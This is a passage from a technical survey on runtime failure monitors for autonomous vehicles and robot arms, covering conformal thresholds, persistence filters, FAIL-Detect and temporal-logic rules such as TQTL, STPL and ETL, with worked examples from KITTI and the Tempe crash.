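The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. Angelopoulos and Bates bound the effect in terms of total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the new conditions are at a distance of 0.05 from those of every held-out case, a 10% limit can rise to almost 20%, but in practice nobody knows this distance.

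If the developer knows how the mix of inputs has changed, weights can correct for it. Suppose night frames make up 10% of the held-out data but 50% of the driving. Each night frame then counts five times and each daytime frame 0.56 times when the program computes the threshold. The threshold then depends on fewer cases, so it varies more. Weighting also cannot correct for conditions missing from the held-out data, such as fog. This is a problem for an out-of-distribution monitor, because the guarantee holds only while the inputs are familiar.

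### Waiting for several alarms

A persistence filter responds only when the monitor flags at least k of the last n frames. Suppose the monitor flags 1% of acceptable frames, independently of one another. The probability that it flags at least three out of five is about 1 in 100,000, so the 1,080 false alarms an hour fall to about one. If a real failure lasts for five frames and the monitor has a 95% chance of catching each one, the filter detects the failure 99.9% of the time. It cannot detect a failure that lasts only one or two frames.

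The calculation is too optimistic because false alarms are not independent. A plastic bag that looks strange in one frame will probably look strange in the next ten, so the filter lets that alarm through. Developers therefore have to measure the filtered rate on whole recordings instead of calculating it from the per-frame rate.

Some monitors add up scores instead of counting alarms. *Online Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2020) accumulates evidence from frame to frame and derives a lower bound on the average time between false alarms, which is more useful to an operator than a false-alarm rate per frame. But the bound also assumes that successive pieces of evidence are independent.

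Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, compared ways of adding up scores for robot arms. A monitor that used only the current step flagged most of the successful runs. Summing the score over a sliding window of recent steps greatly reduced these false alarms and delayed detection only slightly. Summing over the whole run could raise accuracy, but the alarms came much later. The researchers attribute much of that accuracy to failed runs lasting longer and so building up a larger total.

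Using more frames does not make up for a weak score. In one version of the lidar monitor, increasing the window from one frame to eight reduced the false alarm rate at 95% detection only from 82.6% to 77.4%, and a window of four frames did not reduce it at all.

In Tempe, Uber's software suppressed hard braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real, much as a persistence filter would. The car travelled nearly 19 metres in that time, and the NTSB found that the software did not alert the operator until the second was over. A false warning is much less dangerous than a false emergency stop, so a designer can delay the brakes and still sound the warning immediately.

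### Thresholds that vary over a task

A constant threshold often works poorly for a robot that carries out a task from start to finish. Even in a successful run, the score may be low while an arm reaches for a cup and high while it grips the cup. A threshold high enough for the grip then misses trouble during the reach. Setting a separate threshold at every step creates a different problem, because each step is another chance for a false alarm. With a 1% false-alarm rate at each of 50 independent steps, about 40% of successful runs would trigger at least one false alarm.

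Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, developed a method that solves both problems by treating a whole run as a single case. *Foresight* (2026) gives a one-sided version for robots. Let μ_t be the average score at step t over successful runs and σ_t a measure of its spread. For each held-out successful run i, with scores s_t⁽ⁱ⁾, the program computes the largest deviation at any step,

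R_i = max_t (s_t⁽ⁱ⁾ − μ_t) / σ_t.

It then chooses a value q from the sorted R_i by the conformal rule and raises an alarm when a new score reaches μ_t + qσ_t. Suppose q = 2.5 and the score averages 2 with a spread of 0.5 during the reach, and 6 with a spread of 2 during the grip. The thresholds are then 3.25 and 11, so a score of 5 triggers an alarm during the reach but not during the grip. Because R_i covers every step, the limit applies to the chance of any false alarm in the entire run. However, each run supplies only one R_i, so a 5% limit needs at least 19 held-out successful runs, however many frames they contain.

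Römer and colleagues compared this band with a constant threshold and separate thresholds for each step. They proved that the band and the constant threshold limit false alarms per run, but this guarantee does not cover the separate thresholds. Their monitor, FIPER, raises an alarm only when the observations look unfamiliar and the robot's planned actions are very uncertain. The results below are averages over five tasks and over target false alarm rates from 1% to 10%.

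| Threshold | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Time of alarm, as a share of the longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Time-varying band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Separate for each step | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |

The band caught more failures than the constant threshold but raised a few more false alarms. Both had false alarm rates above even the highest target of 10%, probably because many test runs used altered objects or positions that the held-out runs did not include. Römer and colleagues also used the same runs to fit one of the scores and to set the thresholds, which violates an assumption of the proof. They preferred the thresholds for each step because early alarms counted heavily in their measure of performance. A warehouse that has to stop work after every alarm might prefer the band.

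### FAIL-Detect

FAIL-Detect, presented by Xu, Nguyen and colleagues in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), is one of the fullest examples of such a monitor. It monitors robots that have learned a task by imitating human demonstrations. These robots can fail in too many ways for anyone to collect examples of them all. Even in a simple task like putting a square nut on a peg, the nut can slip out early, slip out late, land at an angle or stay on the table. FAIL-Detect therefore uses only successful runs, both to learn its score and to set its threshold.

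Its best score, logpZO, comes from a flow-matching model of the robot's observations, which combine image features with the positions of the robot's own parts. During training, the program mixes an observation O with Gaussian noise Z in varying proportions, and a network f learns to predict the difference Z − O from the mixture. In operation, the monitor runs the network once on the new observation, computes

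Ẑ = O + f(O, 0),

and uses the squared length ‖Ẑ‖² as the score. The 0 means that the mixture contains no noise yet. Xu and colleagues reason that a familiar observation leads to ordinary Gaussian noise, while an unfamiliar one leads to a long and therefore improbable noise vector.

The formula also has a simpler interpretation. If training pairs observations with noise at random, an observation on its own gives no information about Z, so the network's best prediction for Z is its average, which is zero. The score would then be near zero for familiar observations and would grow with the network's error on unfamiliar ones. Under either interpretation, a high score is suspicious. The monitor also avoids computing the slow divergence integral that an exact likelihood requires.

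The threshold is a time-varying band with a target false-alarm rate of 5% per run. The average score at each step is computed from one group of successful runs, and the band's width from a separate group. Xu and colleagues used 523 to 693 runs to set the width in simulation, with robots trained by flow matching, and 12 to 23 runs on real robots. Five of the eight real-robot configurations had fewer than 19 runs, too few for any finite band to guarantee a 5% rate. With 12 runs, the lowest rate a finite band can guarantee is 1 in 13, or 7.7%.

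The four simulated tasks were placing the nut, moving a can, assembling a frame for hanging tools, and passing a hammer from one arm to another. To create unfamiliar conditions, the researchers raised the camera by 10 centimetres during the run. Two real arms folded a red towel and cleaned up a spill. In the folding task, either a person pulled the towel out of place after the first fold, or the towel started out crumpled beside a blue spatula the robot had never seen. In the spill task, the robot had to use a green towel after training with only white and grey ones.

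Xu and colleagues tested logpZO against eight other scores, including the exact log-likelihood from the same flow model, the jerkiness of the planned movements, and random network distillation (RND). RND trains one network to imitate another, randomly initialised network, and the imitation is poor on unfamiliar inputs. Two other scores, PCA-kmeans and STAC, came from existing failure detectors. PCA-kmeans measures the distance from an observation to the nearest of 64 clusters of training data. STAC samples 256 possible plans at each step and checks whether they agree with the plans from the step before.

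The measure of performance was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes left alone, so a monitor that always raises an alarm gets 50%. With the best score for each task picked after the fact, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robots. A developer who had to choose one score beforehand would probably do worse. The safest choice would have been logpZO, which was among the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons, just ahead of RND with 10. On the nut task, logpZO took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC. In nearly every simulated setting, STAC's alarms came after a successful run would already have ended.

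Part of STAC's delay came from its constant threshold. When Xu and colleagues replaced this with a time-varying band on the nut task, the average alarm moved from step 352 to step 119. A successful run takes about 151 steps. Weighted accuracy, which gives more weight to whichever outcome is rarer, rose from 0.38 to 0.76, but on the can task with the raised camera, it fell from 0.26 to 0.05.

The most serious failure occurred on the real robots. When the researchers fitted the band to runs in familiar conditions and then changed the conditions, most of the scores performed worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. With the green towel, the robots still cleaned up the spill in 52% or 76% of 50 runs, depending on how they had been trained. But they often moved slowly or jerkily, and their scores were higher than in successful runs under familiar conditions. Xu and colleagues suggest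 that some of these runs should perhaps count as failures. That may be reasonable for a jerky robot near people, but it means changing what the monitor is supposed to catch after seeing the results.

They also fitted separate bands to successful runs in each new condition. This helped, but the developer has to know the new conditions in advance and collect successful runs in them. In simulation, the band fitted to familiar conditions still worked after the camera moved, so how much a change degrades the band depends on how much it affects the robot's behaviour.

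Other groups have since retested logpZO. Römer and colleagues measured an average balanced accuracy of 69% on their five tasks, compared with 78% for FIPER. Accuracy for logpZO ranged from 55% for pushing a T-shaped block to 92% for pushing a chair. *SAFE* (2025) tested logpZO on robots that follow written instructions, after adapting it to learn from failures too. Its AUROC was 0.80 on tasks used to train the monitor and 0.71 on new tasks, where the paper's own method reached 0.78.

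*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) and *FailureSpot* (2026) still fit the band to successful runs. *FailureSpot* also compares the timing of alarms with the moment a person judged that the robot had gone wrong. Accuracy over whole runs doesn't account for timing, so an alarm in the first second counts as correct even if the robot doesn't drop a cup until a minute later.

### Thresholds that adapt

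Xu and colleagues propose adjusting the target rate during operation as a possible remedy for changed conditions. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, had already introduced a simple rule for this:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(a − err_t).

Here a is the desired error rate, α_t is the rate used to compute the threshold at step t, and γ is the step size. For a monitor that limits false alarms, err_t is 1 after a false alarm and 0 after an acceptable case without an alarm. With a = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each false alarm lowers α_t by 0.009, which raises the threshold, and each acceptable case without an alarm raises α_t by 0.001. These changes balance when one acceptable case in ten triggers an alarm, even if conditions have changed.

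A large step size γ reacts quickly but makes the threshold fluctuate, while a small one can leave it wrong for a long time. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) points out that much of the original theory also assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of comparison scores, although both need updating when conditions change. A later algorithm runs several copies of the rule with different step sizes and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) sets out this algorithm step by step.

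All these versions need the true outcome before each update. A weather forecast can be checked against the next day's temperature, but a car may never receive data showing whether its detector missed someone. If the program counted every alarm as false, it would raise the threshold during a lasting fault until only about a tenth of the frames triggered an alarm, even though the fault was still present. Adaptation is more promising where a later measurement reveals the true outcome. For the taxiing aircraft that Sharifi and colleagues studied, GPS shows a few seconds later whether a forecast of the distance from the centreline was right.

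## Writing label stability and other rules in temporal logic

A score measures how unusual an input or a run is. A rule like "a cyclist stays a cyclist" is about the order of a detector's outputs, and in plain English it leaves a lot open, such as how long the label must last and what happens when the cyclist rides out of the picture. An engineer who writes the rule in temporal logic has to settle these points, because a program evaluates the formula exactly as written. The logic adds a few operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not":

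- **Always**, written □φ, is true if φ holds now and at every later moment: "the car always stays below 30 mph".
- **Eventually**, written ◇φ, is true if φ holds now or at some later moment: "the car eventually stops".
- **Until**, written φ U ψ, is true if ψ holds at some point and φ holds at every moment before that: "the brakes stay on until the car has stopped". If the car never stops, this is false, even if the brakes stay on forever.

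A subscript adds a time bound, so ◇[0,2] means "within two seconds". The operators can be nested, and most monitoring rules have the form □(p → ◇[0,2] q), which means that whenever p happens, q follows within two seconds. The arrow means "if the left side is true, then so is the right" and is false only when the left side is true and the right side is false, so a rule of this form is true of any trace in which p never happens.

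### Signal temporal logic and the robustness value

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, applies these operators to measured quantities such as speed or distance. Fainekos and Pappas later worked out how to replace its yes-or-no verdict with a robustness value, a number that is positive when a trace satisfies a rule and negative when it violates it. The calculation works from the inside of the formula outwards:

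- The value of d < 5 is 5 − d, and the value of d > 5 is d − 5.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" takes the larger. Since p → q means "not p, or q", its value is the larger of −p and q.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over the period it covers, and "eventually" takes the largest.

Suppose the taxiing aircraft from earlier sections must stay within 5 metres of the centreline, and GPS gives these distances d:

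| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d, in metres | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Value of d < 5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Value of d < 3 | −0.5 | −1.4 | −2.2 | −1.1 | 0.2 |

The rule □(d < 5) has a robustness value of −0.2, the lowest number in its row, and ◇(d < 3) has 0.2, the highest in its row. The size of the value shows how much measurement error the verdict can tolerate. If the GPS can be wrong by more than 0.2 metres, the aircraft may not have broken the first rule. But the value depends on a single moment, so an aircraft that spent an hour 5.2 metres from the centreline would also get −0.2.

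The robustness value is harder to interpret for a conditional rule. For example, □(d > 4 → ◇[0,2] d < 3) requires that whenever the aircraft is more than 4 metres off, it comes within 3 metres in the next two seconds. At second 1 it is 4.4 metres off, and by second 3 it has only come back to 4.1, which misses the target by 1.1 metres. But the value at second 1 is −0.4, the larger of −0.4 and −1.1, because the rule would not have applied if the aircraft had been 0.4 metres closer. A robustness value measures the smallest change that would make the trace acceptable, which may be smaller than the failure the engineer cares about.

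### What video requires

STL works on a fixed set of signals, but a detector outputs a class, a confidence and a box for each object, so its set of signals changes as objects enter and leave the picture. A stability rule also has to compare an object with itself in an earlier frame. It therefore needs a tracker, a program that records which detections belong to the same object by giving each object an identity number and trying to keep it from frame to frame.

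Researchers at Arizona State University and the University of Southern California (USC) developed Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) for this kind of data. The patent application *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fainekos, Amor and colleagues, 2020) defines TQTL by adding two devices to the usual temporal-logic operators. The first, written "x.", stores the current frame number in the variable x so that a later part of the formula can refer back to it. The second is a quantifier over objects, where ∀id@x means "for every object in frame x" and ∃id@x means "for at least one object in frame x". The functions C(x, id) and P(x, id) give an object's class and confidence in that frame.

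TQTL formulas also have robustness values. A "for every object" formula has the smallest value among the objects, and a "for at least one object" formula has the largest. A comparison of classes can't be partly true, so its value is +∞ if true and −∞ if false. Any comparison involving an object missing from the frame has the value −∞.

Under this convention, when an object is missing, "the confidence is above 0.6" is false and "the confidence is not 0.6 or below" is true, even though the two look equivalent. A rule in the first form therefore flags every cyclist who rides out of the picture, while a rule in the second form does not flag any cyclist the detector loses.

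TQTL can compare the positions of objects only through functions that a developer supplies, such as the distance between two boxes. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) extends TQTL to Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which treats each box as a set of points. A formula can take the intersection or union of boxes, measure its area, and test whether it is empty. A developer can therefore require that a car not jump across the image between frames, or that every three-dimensional box contain at least one lidar point. Checking an arbitrary STPL formula can take an impractical amount of computation, but the paper identifies a restricted form that a program can check in polynomial time.

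### The cyclist rule, frame by frame

A car that follows a cyclist needs a steady label, because the label determines how the car predicts the cyclist's movement. The standard example of a stability rule requires that if an object is a cyclist with confidence above 0.7, it remains a cyclist with confidence above 0.6 for the next five frames. In TQTL:

□ x. ∀id@x, [ (C(x, id) = cyclist ∧ P(x, id) > 0.7) → □ y. ( x ≤ y ≤ x + 5 → (C(y, id) = cyclist ∧ P(y, id) > 0.6) ) ]

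The outer "always" covers every frame x, and the quantifier covers every object in that frame. If an object is classified as a cyclist with high confidence, the inner "always" checks the object with the same identity in each frame y from x to x + 5. The second threshold is lower so that the confidence can fluctuate a little. *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* (Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh, 2021) points out that this rule needs no ground truth.

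Hekmatnejad and colleagues publish the output of SqueezeDet, a small object detector for driving, on six frames from KITTI, a set of driving videos recorded in Karlsruhe. The table shows the results for the object with identity 2. The last two columns are calculated from the published labels, confidences and boxes.

| Frame | Label | Confidence | Value of "cyclist above 0.6" | Confident pedestrian within 40 pixels |
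|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cyclist | 0.75 | 0.15 | not needed |
| 1 | cyclist | 0.57 | −0.03 | no |
| 2 | pedestrian | 0.65 | −∞ | yes, at 37 pixels |
| 3 | cyclist | 0.59 | −0.01 | yes, at 18 pixels |
| 4 | pedestrian | 0.80 | −∞ | yes, at 23 pixels |
| 5 | cyclist | 0.62 | 0.02 | not needed |

The condition holds in frame 0, where the confidence is 0.75, and frames 1 to 4 all break the requirement, so the inner "always" has a robustness value of −∞. But the whole rule has a value of only −0.05, because an initial confidence of 0.70 would have been too low for the rule to apply. An engineer who sorted violations by robustness value would find this one near the bottom, although the label changed in every frame from 2 to 5.

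Fainekos and colleagues tested the cyclist rule on another stretch of SqueezeDet output from KITTI. It failed because the detector labelled no object a cyclist in frames 84 and 85, and instead reported a pedestrian in the same place. If the car's motion prediction can handle a brief change from cyclist to pedestrian, such an alarm is unnecessary. So they relaxed the rule to also accept a pedestrian with confidence above 0.6 whose box is centred within 40 pixels of where the cyclist was in frame x. Their video satisfied the relaxed rule. In the six frames above, the relaxed rule now holds in frames 2, 3 and 4 but still fails in frame 1, where the confidence is 0.03 too low and no pedestrian is nearby.

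The right number of frames also depends on the frame rate. Five frames last 0.2 seconds at 25 frames a second, the rate assumed for these six frames, but half a second at ten. Rules in both logics can specify time in frames, and STPL rules can also use seconds. Seconds are usually better when the rule reflects how long the car can tolerate an error.

### Class changes in Tempe

Hekmatnejad and colleagues use the Tempe crash to motivate a stricter rule, which requires a new object to receive a class within one second and keep it until it disappears. The next table applies this rule and three others to the lidar labels in the NTSB's timeline. It leaves out confidences, and it also leaves out the initial radar label because comparing that with a lidar label would compare two sensors. Distances are calculated at a constant 43 mph. Under the braking limits of Uber's software, the car needed about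 39 metres to stop.

| Rule | First violation, in seconds before impact | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
| The label never changes | 4.2 (other to vehicle) | 81 m |
| The object gets a class within one second and keeps it ("other" counts as no class) | between 3.8 and 2.7 (vehicle to other) | 73 to 52 m |
| The label never changes from one named class to another | 2.6 (vehicle to bicycle) | 50 m |
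| A bicycle stays a bicycle for five frames | 1.5 (bicycle to other) | 29 m |

The standard cyclist rule would have applied too late to stop the car. It requires a bicycle label, which the software first assigned 2.6 seconds before impact and kept for about a second. The third rule leaves 11 metres, or a little over half a second, for everything that has to happen before braking. The first rule gives the earliest warning, but it also flags every object that starts as "other" and gets a proper label as the car approaches, as it should with a working detector. The second rule avoids this. The software took exactly one second to change "other" to "vehicle", which just met the deadline, but it then broke the rule by dropping the class.

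All four rules depend on the woman keeping one identity. If Uber's software assigned her a new identity each time it discarded her tracking history, each identity would have had only one label, and the data would have satisfied every rule against label changes.

### Limiting drops in confidence

A label can stay the same while the detector's confidence in it falls. Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore also require that confidence in an object never fall by more than 10% within two seconds. If P(x, id) is the confidence for an object in frame x, then P(y, id) must be at least 0.9 × P(x, id) for any later frame y within those two seconds. The rule allows an exception if the frame rate drops below ten frames per second, because the detector then has less data.

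Their example is a car with confidences of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.64 in three successive frames. The limit set by the first frame is 0.63, and both later values are above it. The limit set by the second frame is 0.81, so the fall to 0.64, a drop of 29%, violates the rule. In the six KITTI frames, object 2 violates the rule immediately, when its confidence falls from 0.75 to 0.57.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues consider this version too strict and propose checking only from the frame in which an object first appears. That reduces the number of alarms, but the series 0.7, 0.9, 0.64 now passes, because 0.64 is above the limit set by the first frame. A detector often becomes more confident as an object gets closer, so a limit based on the first, distant view may be too low to catch a later collapse. The strict version also misses slow declines. A confidence that falls by 4% every second never breaks the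 rule, though it drops from 0.9 to about 0.4 in 20 seconds. The strict version also raises an alarm when confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.8, which is probably harmless.

### Experiments on detectors and datasets

In 2019, the group compared SqueezeDet with the widely used YOLO family of detectors on raw driving video. *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* (Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues) proposes using TQTL rules to measure the quality of perception systems on unlabelled video. According to USC's Viterbi engineering school, the most common violations came from objects that a detector missed or misclassified, and phantom objects were also common. In one case, a detector labelled a cyclist seen from behind as a pedestrian because the tyre looked like a thin vertical line.

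Rules can also reveal problems in training data labels. Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote a rule that if a confidently detected object vanishes in the next frame and was not near the edge of the image, another object's box must overlap its own, which would explain why it is hidden. They used this rule to check which objects KITTI's annotators had marked as "largely occluded", and found inconsistencies in 17 of the 21 video sequences. In one sequence of 390 images, the program took less than two seconds to find three suspect frames, each with a car whose label had changed from "partly" to "largely" occluded. An inconsistency is not always a mistake, since annotators have to judge where "partly" ends and "largely" begins. The 17 sequences each had at least one inconsistency, but this count does not show what share of the labels are wrong.

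Another of their rules requires that, if a car is on the road close ahead, the previous frame contain the same car further away. In two consecutive frames from nuScenes, a dataset of camera and lidar recordings, this rule exposed a car that was visible to the camera in the first frame but had no lidar points or label until the second. Such a rule can reveal a missed object only after the detector has found it. This is useful for improving a dataset or a detector, but the warning may come too late on the road.

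These experiments analysed recordings. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, run TQTL rules with spatial operators during operation, in a driving simulator.

Many engineers write similar checks without a formal logic. Researchers at Stanford call these checks model assertions. They are ordinary functions that read a model's recent inputs and outputs and return a number for how serious a problem looks, with zero meaning no problem. A typical one detects flicker, where an object is present in one frame, absent from the next and present again in the one after. In temporal logic, with ○ for "in the next frame", the same check is □ ¬(present ∧ ○(absent ∧ ○ present)). The function is quicker to write and can use anything the programming language offers, but the formula has one fixed meaning, so two companies can put it in a contract, and a general-purpose monitor can run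 it and compute its robustness value without new code. Hekmatnejad and colleagues see such contracts as a use for STPL, since a carmaker needs some way to tell a supplier what its detector must do.

### Rules that pass or fail for the wrong reason

A detector can satisfy every stability rule by making the same mistake in every frame. If it labels a cyclist a pedestrian from start to finish, the cyclist rule never applies. If Uber's software had labelled the woman in Tempe "other" throughout, it would have passed a rule against class changes while predicting that she would stand still.

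A rule can also hold only because its condition is never met. One of Hekmatnejad and colleagues' rules requires a pedestrian detected with confidence above 0.8 to stay above 0.7 for the next second. The six KITTI frames satisfy it only because no pedestrian in them exceeds 0.8, the highest confidence being exactly 0.80. Their rule about disappearing objects also holds on these frames, because every object is close to the edge of the image. Such passes test nothing, and a developer can detect them by counting how often each rule's condition is met.

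Identity errors are harder to notice. Both logics assume that each object keeps a unique number, and both groups matched objects by hand for their KITTI examples. Hekmatnejad and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers in the six frames are still inconsistent. In frame 0, pedestrian 3 is near the middle of the image and pedestrian 4 is on the right. In frame 1, the detector no longer reports the pedestrian in the middle, and the one on the right is now number 3. A rule that every new object must still be present in the next two frames raises a false alarm for object 4, because the detector still reports that pedestrian. The rule also misses the loss of the original pedestrian 3, because another pedestrian now has that number.

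A spatial rule can catch this swap. To check that the camera's frame rate is high enough, Hekmatnejad and colleagues require a car's box to overlap its first position by at least 10% of its area for the next three frames. The car in the six frames passes, with overlaps of 89% or more. If the rule also covered pedestrians, object 3 would fail, because its box jumps about 350 pixels to the right and no longer overlaps its earlier position.

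A rule can also do without identities and match objects by overlap alone. Hekmatnejad and colleagues give a formula that treats two boxes as the same object if they overlap and have the same class. A rule against class changes would have to drop the class condition, because an object whose label changed would no longer count as the same object. With only overlap to go by, the rule would treat two people who walk past each other as one object.

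Anderson, Fainekos and colleagues (2024) note in *Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* that object identities in some datasets are unique only within a single frame. Their alternative method searches video for patterns, much as a text editor searches for strings. It is fast, finding more than 20,000 matches in 296 milliseconds. But its variables refer to objects within one frame, so a query such as "a car in at least three consecutive frames" matches even if the car differs from frame to frame. The method therefore suits questions about scenes better than questions about whether a particular object kept its label.

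Occlusion causes a similar difficulty. When a van passes in front of a cyclist, the cyclist disappears from the detector's output just as if the detector had failed. The cyclist rule treats both cases as violations because it requires the cyclist to be present. A developer can write the rule to cover only frames in which the object appears, as Hekmatnejad and colleagues do for class changes, but then it never flags a missed detection. As a compromise, their rule for disappearances allows an object to be missing only if another box overlaps it. But an overlap in the image does not show which object is in front, so the rule would also allow a detector to lose a cyclist riding in front of a parked van.

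### Embedding Temporal Logic

All the rules so far depend on a detector's list of classes. A robot arm's developer who wants to write "do not drop the cup" first needs a component that recognises dropping, and that component may fail too. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, replace classes with reference images. A pretrained network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar scenes usually get similar lists. The basic statement of Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) is that the current image z is close to at least one reference image g:

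min over g of d(z, g) ≤ ε.

Here d is a distance measure and ε is a threshold. The usual temporal operators combine such statements, so the rule "first grasp the cup, then place it" needs only reference images of a grasp and a placement.

In one example, the reference images show an object that the robot has not grasped, and the rule is that the object must always remain ungrasped. Over four frames, the distances to the nearest reference image are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Subtracting each distance from ε = 0.409 gives 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.018. The robustness value of the rule is the smallest of these, −0.018. The robot violates the rule in the fourth frame, when its gripper grasps the object.

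Whether the monitor recognises a concept in a frame depends on the threshold ε. Kapoor and colleagues offer two ways to set it, both of which need recordings with every frame marked to show whether the concept is present. The first picks the threshold with the highest F1 score, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts frames correctly recognised, FP counts false recognitions and FN counts misses. The second uses conformal prediction to set ε from one score per recording. This score is the largest distance among the frames where the concept is present, so it comes from the frame that is hardest to recognise. For a new recording from the same source, a target error rate of 10% gives the monitor at least a 90% chance of recognising the concept in every frame where it occurs.

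Kapoor and colleagues present a more generous threshold as the safer choice because it reduces misses. This is true for events the robot must avoid, such as collisions. For a goal the robot must reach, however, a more generous threshold makes the monitor more likely to report success when the robot has not reached the goal.

The first test of ETL used a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer, with 40 runs for calibration and 60 for testing. In recognising when the vehicle had reached one corner of the map, the F1 threshold gave a precision of 0.87 (the share of recognitions that were right) and a recall of 0.83 (the share of true cases recognised). The conformal threshold raised recall to 0.93 and lowered precision to 0.79. The monitor also agreed with the true state in more than 98% of frames, but this is weak evidence of accuracy. The other figures imply that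 the vehicle was at the goal in only about 5% of frames, so a monitor that never recognised the goal would have agreed in about 95%.

On simulated robot arms, they compared ETL with logpZO and PCA-kmeans, two of the scores from the FAIL-Detect experiments. The table gives F1 scores.

| Task | ETL, F1 threshold | ETL, conformal threshold | PCA-kmeans | logpZO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 0.897 | 0.887 | 0.852 | 0.844 |
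| Sorting blocks | 0.593 | 0.556 | 0.585 | 0.534 |
| Picking and placing | 0.961 | 0.923 | 0.815 | 0.992 |
| Average | 0.817 | 0.789 | 0.751 | 0.790 |

ETL's lead is small, and it disappears under the conformal threshold. Its practical advantage is that a violated rule shows which step of the task went wrong, whereas logpZO only indicates that the scene looks unusual.

The last tests used DROID, a collection of recordings of real robot arms. On five tasks with two to four steps each, ETL had an average F1 score of 0.813, compared with 0.390 for Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model that was asked whether each step was complete. That model is small and dates from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. ETL identified the correct order of steps in four of the five tasks. It failed where the network represented different steps similarly.

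A larger test used 25 recordings in which the robot grasped an object and later released it, 15 of them for evaluation. ETL got the order right in all 15, but its statement for "released" had a recall of 1.000, a precision of 0.162 and an agreement of 0.163 with the true state. These values imply that the monitor reported a release in almost every frame, including those in which the arm was still approaching with an open gripper. The rule "grasp, then release" would therefore hold as soon as the monitor recognised a grasp, so getting the order right does not show that the monitor could recognise a release.

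## Running a temporal-logic monitor on live data

A program can evaluate a temporal-logic rule on a complete recording, but a monitor in a moving car has to evaluate it on a trace that is still growing with every frame. Monitors therefore use three verdicts. A rule is true if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies it, false if every continuation violates it, and not yet known otherwise.

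Some verdicts are impossible for some rules. The table gives examples for the taxiing aircraft from earlier sections, where d is its distance from the centreline in metres.

| Rule | When it can become true | When it can become false |
|---|---|---|
| Always d < 5 | never | at the first violation |
| Eventually d < 3 | as soon as it happens | never |
| Whenever d > 4, eventually d < 3 | never | never |
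| Whenever d > 4, d < 3 within two seconds | never | when two seconds have passed without a return |

The third rule is useless during operation because the aircraft's behavior so far can never show whether it will come back or drift away for good. The deadline in the fourth rule allows a monitor to detect a violation.

*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) rejects treating the trace so far as complete, because a monitor receives only the beginning of a longer behaviour. Treating it as complete would avoid the "not yet known" verdict, but "eventually d < 3" would then be false until d first fell below 3, and the alarm would sound for an aircraft on its way back.

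To give exact three-valued verdicts, a monitor has to recognise when no continuation could change the answer. This problem is PSPACE-complete, and known methods can take time that grows exponentially with the length of the rule. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) describes a polynomial-time alternative that orders the verdicts false < unknown < true and takes the larger of two verdicts for "or". This method can return unknown for a rule that must be true, such as "the aircraft will turn left or it will not", because each half is unknown on its own.

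Sometimes the monitor cannot detect something a rule refers to, such as a cyclist hidden by a van. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds an "undefined" verdict for such cases. Its monitor can also report that an unsettled rule can no longer be violated, or can no longer be satisfied.

### How a time bound fixes delay and memory

If every temporal operator in a rule has a time bound, a fixed length of trace is always enough to decide whether the rule holds. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, call this the formula length. A comparison such as d < 5 has length zero because it needs only the present moment. Joining two formulas with "and" or "or" gives the length of the longer one, and a temporal operator with the bound [a, b] adds b to the length of the formula it applies to.

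One rule requires a car that has strayed from the lane centre to return within five seconds and then stay close for another five. The rule spans ten seconds, so a monitor may need that long to confirm a recovery. It can report a failure after five seconds at the earliest, if the car is still too far from the centre.

The length of time a rule covers also limits how much data the monitor must store, because it never needs anything older. A five-frame rule needs at most six frames, including the current one. A one-minute rule at 30 frames a second needs about 1,800, unless the program can summarise them. The outermost "always" of a rule usually has no time limit, so monitors give a separate verdict on the rest of the rule for each starting frame.

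### The five-frame rule, step by step

Under the cyclist rule, a confidently detected cyclist must remain one for the next five frames. To raise alarms, a monitor needs to store only one number for each tracked identity: a countdown of the frames for which the object must still be a cyclist. With each new frame, the program does the following:

1. For every stored identity, look for the object in the frame. If it is there as a cyclist with confidence above 0.6, subtract one from its countdown. Otherwise, raise an alarm and delete the entry.
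2. For every object labelled a cyclist with confidence above 0.7, set the countdown to five.
3. Delete every entry whose countdown is zero.

The next table follows an invented cyclist through seven frames.

| Frame | Detector's output | Countdown after the frame | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cyclist, 0.75 | 5 | |
| 1 | cyclist, 0.68 | 4 | |
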